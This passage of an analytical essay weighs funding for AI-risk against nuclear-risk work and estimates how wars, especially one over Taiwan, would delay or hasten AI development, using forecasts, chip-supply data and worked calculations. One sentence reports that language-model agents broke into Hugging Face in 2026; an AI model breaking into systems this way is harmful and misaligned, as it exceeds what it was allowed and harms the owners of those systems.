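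This is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than the superforecasters did, which would raise their estimates of the risk from AI. In the later survey, their median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 per cent, but 1 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. On the same assumption, the AI experts' estimate rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Dividing these higher figures by each group's estimate for nuclear extinction makes AI about 14 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction for superforecasters and 11 times for experts, instead of five. The comparison is rough, partly because the nuclear estimates did not assume AGI.

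Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Forecasters have also become better at predicting progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that median forecasts for that year were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

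The deeper disagreement is about what advanced AI would do. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, more than a 150-fold difference. On nuclear catastrophe, the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed only twofold.

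Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how people express them. In a public survey by the tournament's organisers, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people gave odds instead of percentages, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The format probably affects specialists less, but nobody knows how much less.

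The nuclear estimates are also dated, because all of them predate the end of New START. About two years before the treaty expired, Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that nuclear risk had gone up. He had kept his original estimate low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to kill everyone, but he had come to expect the arsenals to grow. He also thought one worry about AI had eased, because language models were not inherently agents that pursue goals. That reassurance has weakened, because developers have since built many agents from language models, including those that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

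The older figures suggest that the risk of extinction from AI is between a few times and a hundred times the risk from nuclear weapons. A funder can't use them to narrow that range.

### What the next dollar buys

Suppose AI risk is 10 times as large as nuclear risk and receives 25 times as much money. If the two are equally tractable, the next dollar does 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 times as much good on nuclear risk. Both ratios are realistic. The tournament's extinction estimates give a ratio close to 10 if AGI arrives by 2070, and funding could be $1 billion for AI risk and $40 million for nuclear risk.

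The answer flips easily, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Value in the example | AI is the better choice if |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk ÷ nuclear risk | 10 | it is above 25 |
| AI's tractability ÷ nuclear tractability | 1 | it is above 2.5 |
| Spending on AI safety | $1 billion | it is below $400 million |
| Spending on nuclear risk | $40 million | it is above $100 million |
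| Years until AGI | not used | it is below 30 |

Using Ord's hundredfold ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, the next dollar does four times as much good on AI as on nuclear risk. Using the tournament's fivefold ratio for extinction, it does five times as much good on nuclear risk as on AI, and using the superforecasters' ratio for catastrophe, about 47 times as much. Whether a funder wants to prevent extinction or mass death therefore matters more than most of the arguments about grants.

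The thirty-year limit comes from assuming that AGI will change the world so much that today's nuclear work will no longer matter after it arrives. If nuclear risk is spread evenly over the 75 years to 2100 and AGI is 15 years away, only a fifth of that risk comes before AGI. AI risk is then 50 times as large as the nuclear risk a grant can still affect, and a grant for AI work is worth twice as much as one for nuclear work. If AGI is 30 years away, the two grants are worth the same.

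This is a strong assumption, because the missiles would still exist after AGI and a treaty signed now might still restrain them. Very short timelines also reduce what money can do for AI safety. If AGI were three years away, a grant to train doctoral students would come too late, but a grant for immediate testing would not. Long timelines also strengthen the case for nuclear funding because AI safety may attract much more money before AGI arrives. A commenter on *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* argues that estimates of neglectedness should count expected future spending as well as past spending.

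If $60 million of government spending does the same work as nuclear philanthropy, the nuclear lead disappears. Official budgets are far larger. GiveWell reported in 2015 that the National Nuclear Security Administration had $12.6 billion a year, including $1.9 billion for nonproliferation, and that another American agency had $304 million for detecting nuclear and radiological terrorism. Adding the nonproliferation and detection money to the example would put AI ahead by a factor of about 22.

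However, little of that money pays for what foundations support. GiveWell had the impression that the government gave at most limited support to policy research, advanced training, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy. A government is also unlikely to fund people who lobby against its weapons plans. The smaller philanthropic figure is the better guide for these activities. Someone who counts government money should also add what governments and AI companies spend on AI safety, which the $1 billion leaves out.

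### Does nuclear philanthropy work?

Sceptics of nuclear funding can point to a poor recent record. MacArthur's large bet on ending the production of fissile material failed, and New START expired without a successor. GiveWell noted that the American and Russian arsenals had shrunk steadily since the Cold War, so they might have kept shrinking without more grants, and its contacts saw few ways for new donors to speed this up. Public campaigns have had mixed results. The United States has never ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests, even though a large majority of Americans supported it. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* reports that Toma, who studied the effects of MacArthur's exit, thought some organisations had been on "philanthropic life support" for years and that losing a major funder could be healthy if it forced ineffective groups to close.

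The best reply is the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. According to GiveWell, people in the field generally believe that grants from Carnegie and MacArthur played a major role in getting it passed. The programme eliminated or dismantled 7,514 nuclear warheads, about 15 per cent of the combined US and Soviet total in 1991, as well as 768 intercontinental missiles, 32 nuclear submarines and other weapons.

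Foundations don't deserve all the credit for this, because Congress supplied the money and the Soviet Union's collapse might have produced a similar law without them. Reducing the number of warheads doesn't reduce the chance of war in proportion, though securing warheads kept some from being stolen or sold. Still, the grants were tiny compared with the programme. If they made the programme even slightly more likely, or brought it forward by a year, that benefit could have justified the money spent on many failed projects.

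The president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative described a second, less famous case to GiveWell. She said her organisation helped Serbia return poorly secured nuclear material to Russia, and that this led to an American programme that spent billions of dollars on similar projects. She had an interest in telling the story that way, but it is another example, like Nunn–Lugar, of a small private project influencing a large public budget.

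Both successes depended on governments that wanted help, and today the largest nuclear powers are barely negotiating. A funder who gives now is mostly paying to have experts and plans ready when governments become interested again. That is useful, but the benefits could take decades to appear.

Williams and colleagues estimate more directly what spending could achieve. They asked experts about a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 25 per cent, and that spending $500 million to promote it would raise its chance of adoption from 15 to 25 per cent. That 10-point rise would remove about 2.5 per cent of the risk. Since the experts put the risk at 5 per cent by 2045, the spending would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.125 percentage points.

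If a catastrophe killed 10 million people, the minimum in the survey, the $500 million would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. If a typical nuclear catastrophe killed 100 million, the cost would be $4,000 per life, close to 80,000 Hours' estimate of about $5,000 for saving a life through health work in poor countries. With the superforecasters' medians, saving a life would cost about ten times as much. Multiplying medians is a crude method. Also, $500 million is at least ten years of nuclear philanthropy, so the first few million might do better than the average. But the result does not suggest that nuclear work is hopeless.

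Nobody seems to have asked AI experts the same question. Without a matching figure for AI safety, a funder can only guess whether AI work is 2.5 times as tractable.

### The best case for each choice

The case for putting AI first is strongest for someone who cares mainly about extinction and expects AGI within a couple of decades. Nuclear danger has lasted for eighty years and may continue for many more, whereas the chance to influence how people build the first AGI may come only once. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000. But they chose in 2022, when AI safety had far less money, so they might divide it differently today.

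Donors can also favour nuclear work because it is neglected, without thinking AI funders are wrong. When a field loses a large share of its money, it drops good projects along with bad ones, and a new donor can pick up the good ones. The Founders Pledge analysis adds that groups looking for new funding may be unusually willing to change, so a donor with a modest budget can influence the whole field.

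Christian Ruhl, who manages Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks, looks for neglected work within the nuclear field as well. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're entering a new nuclear age*, he recommends that many philanthropists focus on "right of boom" work, which limits the damage after the first weapon goes off, instead of traditional prevention. Founders Pledge says that philanthropists have severely neglected this work, which includes controlling escalation and ending a war quickly. It needs funding in advance because a war might be over in hours, too soon for anything governments spent after it began to help. For example, 80,000 Hours asked Ruhl how leaders could de-escalate once the usual means of communication had been knocked out. A replacement would almost certainly have to be built before the attack.

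Others would put nuclear risk first because the weapons exist and have killed people, while the most dangerous AI systems are still hypothetical. A 1979 American government report cited by GiveWell estimated that an all-out war would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of people in Russia within 30 days. The arsenals were then about three times as large as in 2015, but such a war would still require no new technology. This is a good argument for someone who wants to prevent mass death over the next few decades.

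This argument works less well for extinction, because the nuclear route to extinction is speculative too. Estimates of it rely on models of nuclear winter that nobody can test, and doubts about those models were a major source of disagreement in the tournament. Uncertainty about AI is no reason to treat its risk as zero. Someone who thought the worried group's estimate of 20 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent equally credible should act on the average, about 10 per cent.

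The same formula that puts nuclear work ahead in the example also favors splitting the money between the two risks. As money moves from AI to nuclear risk, the next dollar spent on nuclear work does less good and the next dollar spent on AI does more, until the two do equal good. If the risks are equally tractable, this happens when AI spending is ten times nuclear spending, matching the ratio of the risks. Of the $1.04 billion in the example, about $945 million would go to AI and $95 million to nuclear work, so the best change is to move about $55 million from AI to nuclear work. With the tournament's fivefold ratio, nuclear work should get about $173 million. With Ord's ratio, it should get only $10 million, less than it has now.

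Some funds already divide their money among several risks. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022) describes one that covers war between great powers, nuclear weapons, AI and biological threats. Splitting makes most sense for funders large enough to change how much good the next dollar does in a field. Someone with $10,000 to give can't noticeably change that in either field, and would do better to give it all to the cause where it seems likely to do the most good.

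## How much would a nuclear war set AI development back?

A nuclear war far from the chip industry might delay advanced AI by a few months, while a full exchange between great powers could delay it by decades or prevent it permanently. Between those extremes, the delay depends mostly on whether the few factories that make advanced chips keep working. Even a conventional war over Taiwan could close most of them.

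### What AI development needs

New chips would be the hardest input to replace, because so many companies help make them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how an AI processor is made. The American company NVIDIA designs it with specialised software. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) may make the part that does the calculations, and SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that sit beside that part. Another plant joins these pieces into one package, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the finished systems. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A war could therefore cause a shortage even if TSMC were unharmed, for example by cutting off memory from South Korea.

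The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a chip factory, or fab, typically takes three to five years to build. Spending more can shorten this, but each further reduction costs more. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that costs start to climb steeply once the world's stock of AI hardware grows by more than about 50% in a year.

Data centres that survived could keep training and running AI as long as they had electricity and spare parts. But AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Owners retire some working chips because better ones have come out, and they would presumably keep these in a shortage, but the surviving stock would still shrink every year.

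Even an undamaged data centre is useless without power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' current efforts could support training runs that draw 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A government short of electricity would probably supply hospitals, water pumps and arms factories first. Engineers can often repair power lines within days or weeks, but large transformers are made to order and can take a year or more to replace.

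Skilled people are easier to move than factories, though their skills aren't always as useful elsewhere. An AI researcher can work wherever there is compute, but a chip engineer's knowledge is about particular machines and processes, and much of it is unwritten. Haver Analytics reports that leading-edge research, trial production and the know-how for the most advanced chips remain in Taiwan even as TSMC builds factories abroad.

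AI development also needs investors and open trade. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of the largest AI machines mainly to a surge in investment, which paid for better systems that attracted users and more investment. A war could interrupt that cycle even in countries it never reached, because frightened investors hold on to cash and customers buy less in a recession. Private money could return within months of a peace settlement, much sooner than a lost fab could be replaced, and governments might make up some of the shortfall during the war.

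### How much the world depends on Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's high-end chips, according to Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. For the very latest generation the share is higher still. UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says that nearly all of TSMC's 2-nanometre chips come from the island. (The nanometre figure is a label for the generation of the manufacturing process, and lower numbers are newer.)

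Broader definitions of "advanced" give lower figures. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites an older estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Taiwan has 68 per cent of capacity for chips of 16 nanometres or below, and 80 per cent of capacity that uses ASML's most advanced machines. AI depends on the newest chips, so the higher figures are the better guide here.

TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures include older kinds of chip and TSMC's fabs abroad, so they reflect TSMC's dominance more than Taiwan's.

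There is little spare capacity to replace lost chip production. The Tribune reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were running at full capacity, and in December the company's chief executive told customers he had no more wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) to give them.

The main alternative is TSMC's campus in Arizona. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) describes a $265 billion plan, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Only one fab is producing chips in volume. The dates below also draw on Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

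| Arizona fab | Progress in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | Making 4-nanometre chips | Since late 2024 |
| Second | TSMC is installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027, at 3 nanometres |
| Third | Under construction, with equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade, at 2 nanometres and below |
| Fourth | Site preparation had begun by July | No date given |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No date given |

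TSMC announced the first fab in 2020, so it took more than four years to reach volume production. That was in peacetime, with help from Taiwanese engineers and, later, up to $6.6 billion in American grants. A wartime project might get more money and face fewer legal delays, but it would be limited to the staff and suppliers still available.

Dependence on Taiwan should fall as these fabs open. TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28 per cent of the world's advanced capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* names Samsung as the other leader in the race to 2 nanometres, with Intel and Japan's Rapidus as challengers. A war in 2032 would therefore probably delay AI less than the same war in 2027.

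### What a conventional war over Taiwan would cost

Published estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion's forecast that world chip production would be at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These estimates partly measure different things, since rivals might match TSMC's technology in 20 months and still need years to build enough fabs to match its output. The 15-year figure also assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including materials that fabs in other countries need, and it dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona plant had made any chips.

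The damage would extend well beyond chips. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* lists losses of 40 per cent for Taiwan, 23 per cent for South Korea, 11 per cent for China and 6.6 per cent for the United States.

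These totals depend heavily on how far production is assumed to fall when chips run short. In an earlier version of Bloomberg's analysis, production of smartphones and similar goods fell by 60 per cent in a blockade of Taiwan, and by 85 per cent in a war that also cut off much of South Korea's output. The Columbian's *Xi Biden and the 10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan* explains that the model reduces production in line with the supply of chips, and calls the scope for replacing Taiwan's output, or drawing on stocks, a key uncertainty. The losses would be smaller if manufacturers found ways around the shortage.

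It is also unclear which country would gain an advantage in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, because the West relies on Taiwan for its lead in chips. The Taiwan essay draws a less certain conclusion, since China also gets much of its compute from Taiwanese fabs, and a war would end American chip sales to China and bring a crackdown on smuggling. The United States would still have chip production in Arizona and at Intel. If only one country lost its supply of chips, the delay to AGI might be short.

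### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast

Very few people have estimated the chance that war will delay AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had trained in semiconductor physics. They set a high bar for transformative AGI. It had to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including physical work, which would require cheap and capable robots. They split this into ten steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied these to get a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

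One of the ten steps is avoiding derailment by war, which they put at 70 per cent. The other 30 per cent comes from two judgments:

chance that war derails AGI = 40% (a severe war by 2042) × 75% (that it pushes AGI past 2042)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from other people's forecasts to reach their 40 per cent estimate. In 2021 six superforecasters gave a 14 per cent chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over fifteen years is 36 per cent. Forecasts of a war between great powers ranged from about 20 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, perhaps 30 per cent for Taiwan and 10 per cent for a global war, then raised the total because a rival on the brink of AGI would give other states a reason to fight.

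They estimated nuclear war separately, with a 10 per cent chance of one between great powers and a 70 per cent chance that it would be severe enough to delay AGI past the deadline. Together these give a 7 per cent chance of such a delay, which appears to be included in the 30 per cent. So even in this forecast, most of the risk to AI's timetable comes from a conventional war over Taiwan.

A critic objected that AGI was quite possible without TSMC, since Samsung seemed only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and NVIDIA had recently used Samsung to make some of its processors. The two forecasters replied that they had never assumed otherwise. They expected the loss of TSMC to delay AGI by a handful of years, because NVIDIA would have to bid for space in Samsung's fabs, adapt its designs to a different process and fix early manufacturing faults, while TSMC's other customers tried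 to do the same. At the time they doubted that NVIDIA could outbid Apple. That is less of a concern now that NVIDIA is TSMC's biggest customer, with Apple close behind, according to The Korea Times. In a shortage, AI companies could probably buy a large share of the remaining chips.

In the same reply, the forecasters said that a delay of a few years might have a 50 per cent chance of pushing AGI past 2043. Using that figure instead of their original 75 per cent would lower the chance of derailment from 30 to 20 per cent. The right figure depends on when AGI would otherwise have arrived. Suppose a war delays AGI by four years. If AGI was equally likely to arrive at any point in the last five years before the 2043 deadline, the delay would make it miss the deadline in 80 per cent of cases. If it was equally likely to arrive at any point in the last ten years, the figure would be 40 per cent.

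AI's progress since 2023 therefore weakens their estimate for war as well as their forecast for AGI. They gave only a 60 per cent chance that anyone would find the algorithms by 2043, and a 40 per cent chance that AI would then learn tasks faster than people do. AI has since achieved gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, and between 2019 and 2025 the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months. If AGI is closer than they thought, there is less time for a war to come first. On the superforecasters' figures, the chance of a Taiwan conflict is 14 per cent over the next five years, compared with 36 per cent over fifteen. If AGI is closer, a delay of several years could also still end well before 2043.

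Faster progress does not refute everything in the paper. Its requirement for cheap robots has little to do with mathematics or software, and its argument that rivals might fight over AGI becomes more pressing as AGI gets closer. Prices on betting markets have also implied a higher risk over Taiwan than the superforecasters estimated. The Taiwan essay cites Manifold prices that imply a 22 per cent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37 per cent chance before 2030, though its author thinks the first figure is a little high.

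War also makes little difference to their overall estimate, since removing that step would raise the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 only from 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent.

### A worked example of a two-year chip stop

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether a war would delay AGI past a particular date. A simple calculation gives a better idea of the length of the delay.

AI improves because developers get more compute and because better algorithms do more with it. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. Now suppose that a war stops all new chips for two years but leaves existing machines running. Algorithms alone then supply this share of the usual pace:

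ln 3 ÷ ln 15 = 1.10 ÷ 2.71 = 41%

The calculation uses logarithms because the gains multiply. Developers would normally achieve a 3-fold improvement in about five months. Over the two years they make 0.81 years' worth of normal progress, so the stop sets them back about 1.2 years.

This assumes that only effective compute matters, that every surviving machine stays in use, that algorithms improve as fast as before, and that compute returns to 5-fold growth as soon as the stop ends. It also assumes that no fab makes AI chips, but this simplification has little effect. If production continued at a tenth of the previous year's level, the stock of compute would grow by only 16 per cent in two years, equivalent to about three weeks of normal progress.

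The assumption about algorithms is more doubtful. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a chip stop could slow algorithms too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe the link with an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the efficiency of algorithms, *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much extra compute helps them. The higher β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate. In the long run, this makes AI's progress proportional to the growth of compute, and if compute stops growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency gradually falls. With β set at 1 for illustration, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. Algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient over the two years instead of 9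 times, and the delay grows to 1.6 years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes built using the same methods. The length of task a model could handle rose fairly steadily with the compute used to train it, but levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't regard this as decisive. They also estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3-fold in the example.

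Their equation leaves out the possibility that AI systems could take over much of the research and speed up algorithmic progress even without new chips. METR attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, which is an early sign of this. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, effective compute would grow 30-fold in a normal year, and algorithms would supply ln 6 ÷ ln 30, or 53 per cent, of the usual pace. The two-year stop would then set AI development back by about 0.95 years.

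The table shows how far the answer moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Normal progress made in the two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.81 years | 1.2 years |
| Compute normally grows 3.7-fold a year | 0.91 years | 1.1 years |
| Algorithms improve 6-fold a year | 1.05 years | 0.95 years |
| A quarter of the remaining machines fail each year | 0.60 years | 1.4 years |
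| Algorithms slow for lack of new compute (β = 1) | 0.43 years | 1.6 years |
| Algorithms stop improving | None | 2 years |

The second row comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that if current trends continue, training compute in 2030 would be 10,000 times that used for GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. At that rate, compute would grow about 3.7-fold a year.

Developers could also shorten the delay by pooling the chips they had. The same report cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10 and 40 per cent of the world's AI chips in data centres. If a government or a merger gave one developer all of them, its compute would rise 2.5- to 10-fold, equivalent to about four to ten months of normal progress. This would work only once, and countries at war would be unlikely to pool their chips, but even partial pooling would help.

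Chip production in Taiwan may stop for more than two years, given how long fabs take to build. A four-year stop would set AI development back about 2.4 years if algorithms keep improving at their current pace, and 3.4 years if they slow as in the β = 1 case. A setback of one to four years therefore seems reasonable for a war that closes Taiwan's fabs but spares most of the world's data centres and researchers.

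Even a milder slowdown in compute growth could delay AI by years. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly after about 2028. The projected date at which AI could complete month-long software tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033, and the same milestone at 80 per cent reliability was delayed by seven years. A long recession after a war could have a similar effect even if every chip factory survived.

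### How the delay grows with the war

Nobody seems to have published estimates of how long different kinds of nuclear war would delay AI development. The ranges below are rough judgments based on the recovery times above, and the last two are little more than guesses.

| War | Chips | Data centres and power | People, money and trade | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war over Taiwan | Most advanced production stops | Mostly intact | Deep world recession, loss of Taiwanese expertise | 1 to 4 years |
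| Regional nuclear war far from the chip industry | Production continues | Intact outside the region | Recession, trade and food shortages | A few months to 2 years |
| Limited exchange between great powers | Anything from delays to a long stop | Damage and power cuts in some countries | Financial panic, broken trade links | 1 to 10 years |
| Full exchange | Production ends | Mostly lost or without power | Collapse of trade and many governments | Decades, or permanent |

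A regional nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, would leave nearly all of the AI supply chain intact. The delay would come mainly from frightened investors and from soot reducing harvests elsewhere. Taiwan and South Korea import most of their fuel and much of their food, so a breakdown in trade could slow their chip factories even though the fighting was thousands of kilometres away. If trade continued, developers in the United States and China might lose only a few months.

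The location of a limited nuclear exchange could matter as much as its size. If it grew out of a war over Taiwan, it would worsen a chip shortage that had already begun. If it stayed within Europe, Asian fabs might keep running for a while, but a long interruption of supplies from ASML would leave them short of parts and unable to expand. In either case, governments would probably take control of electricity, transport and perhaps data centres. The delay to AI development could be much shorter than ten years if the fighting ended quickly and both sides believed it was over. If both sides kept expecting another strike, few investors would pay for a fab that takes years to build.

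The calculation for a chip stop does not work for a full nuclear exchange. For a 30-year stop, the formula gives a delay of only about 18 years, because it assumes that algorithms would keep tripling in efficiency every year, becoming about 200 trillion times more efficient, on machines that would have worn out long before then. It also assumes that war interrupts only compute, but a full exchange would also destroy or divert the researchers, the electricity and the companies that paid for both.

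Recovery would also have to happen in order. Survivors would need farming, power and transport before they could make pure chemicals and precision machinery, and they would need both of those to build a lithography machine, let alone a chip factory. A shortage at any stage would hold up everything after it. The delay to AI would then be the time it takes to rebuild an advanced industrial economy, which can't be estimated from measured growth rates for AI.

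### What would survive, and how a hardware overhang could shorten the delay

Survivors would not have to invent AI again. Thousands of published papers explain how language models work, and copies exist in libraries and on computers all over the world. Survivors would also know that the approach works, which would save them a great deal of searching. Even a society that took fifty years to make good chips again could skip much of the research that came before the first language models.

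Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, could survive too, since one copy in a safe place is enough. A group with the weights and a modest number of working chips could run a model without training it again. But storage devices usually decay within years or decades, so unless someone kept copying the weights to new devices, they would help most after a short interruption.

Trained people are the most useful survivors and the hardest to preserve. IBTimes UK reports that TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, some of whom could help start production elsewhere if Taiwan were cut off. But their skills would last only as long as they kept working in the field. After twenty years without a fab, most would have retired or forgotten the details, and the next generation would have to learn from books.

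Better algorithms would also let old machines do more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that algorithmic progress may greatly reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires. In the two-year example, algorithms become 9 times as efficient during the stop, so by the end one surviving data centre could do work that would have needed nine at the start.

A hardware overhang could then make up some of the lost time. If a blockade kept finished chips from leaving Taiwan while the fabs kept running, they would pile up, and developers would get many months of production at once when the blockade ended. A long power cut could have a similar effect, although researchers would have had little chance to test new methods while the machines were idle.

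If the fabs were lost, there would be no such stockpile. AI could still catch up, but only if the new fabs expanded faster than the industry had grown before. At the end of the two-year stop, the world would have one twenty-fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had. If compute then grew 10-fold a year instead of 5-fold, the gap would halve every year and close after about four and a half years. If growth only returned to 5-fold, the 1.2-year delay would never shrink.

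## Could war, or preparation for it, speed AI development up?

Preparing for war can speed up AI development, and so can a war that doesn't disrupt the chip industry. The gain would probably be a matter of months, because private companies already spend so much on AI that defence money adds little. If a war closed the factories that make advanced chips, no likely military programme would make up for all the lost time.

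### How danger could hasten AI

A frightened government can pay for more research and computers. It can drop safety rules that slow developers down, or make companies pool their chips and staff in a national programme. It may also stop sharing information with its rivals. Secrecy does not speed up AI development, and often slows research, but it leaves governments without the information they need to agree on limits and check that others keep to them.

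Skipping outside safety tests would now bring a new AI model's release forward by weeks at most. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reports that outside testers usually get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held finished models back for many months. A war scare could save more time by ending voluntary delays such as Anthropic's current one. Other companies might then relax their safeguards too, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their policies by 2025 that they might do so if others did.

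The American armed forces have already started pushing against such limits. The Pentagon has been in a dispute for months with Anthropic, which tried to bar the military from using its model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Antena 3's *Pentagonul vrea 54 de miliarde de dolari pentru drone autonome*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's. In May 2026 a senator asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, whether its directive on autonomous weapons was keeping up. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him as saying that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. Michael was talking about what adversaries could now do, which is usually an argument for loosening a rule, though an update could also tighten it.

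### What the Second World War hastened, and what it delayed

People who expect war to speed AI up are usually thinking of the Manhattan Project. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Without the war, probably no one would have paid that much for a weapon that might not have worked.

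The bomb was only one part of American wartime research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to work on radar, rockets, jet engines, electronic computing and the mass production of penicillin, and it funded some of the early research on fission. According to archival records that Gross and Sampat (2023) collected for *America, Jump-Started*, OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share and nearly twice the Cold War peak.

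To measure the lasting effect, Gross and Sampat compared "clusters", each a single technology in a single county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. Clusters with and without OSRD money had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 those with the most OSRD money were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with none. Electronics patents in Middlesex, the centre of radar research, rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell briefly, and by 1960 were ten times their pre-war level. New firms moved in and inventors learned from one another. The original contractors and further government money were not the main sources of the growth.

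This is the best evidence that a war can push a technology forward for decades, though it fits AI less well than it first appears. The evidence comes from comparing clusters, so some of the growth may have come from firms and engineers who would otherwise have worked somewhere else. Doubling OSRD's share of a cluster's patents in the 1940s was associated with 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. Gains that slow would come too late to affect AGI if AGI is ten years away.

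The Second World War delayed other work. American companies started commercial television broadcasts in 1941 but had to stop making sets in 1942 because the armed forces needed the factories and engineers, and most households didn't get a television until the 1950s. Gross and Sampat found that wartime research permanently shifted American invention towards electronics and communications, which left the people who moved into those fields unavailable for other work. The First World War was worse for research because it pulled scientists out of their laboratories and disrupted universities and firms. OSRD avoided much of this disruption in the Second World War by paying scientists to stay in research.

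By 1940, scientists had shown that the basic ideas behind penicillin, radar and fission worked, but they lacked the money to turn them into products. Washington had funded very little research outside agriculture before the war, so the first few billion dollars made a huge difference. AI today, by contrast, has plenty of investors. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat think the wartime system still has lessons for other crises but warn against generalising too far from it. They also note that people who want to copy it tend to invoke the Manhattan Project, although the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran the broader effort.

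### Cold War computing

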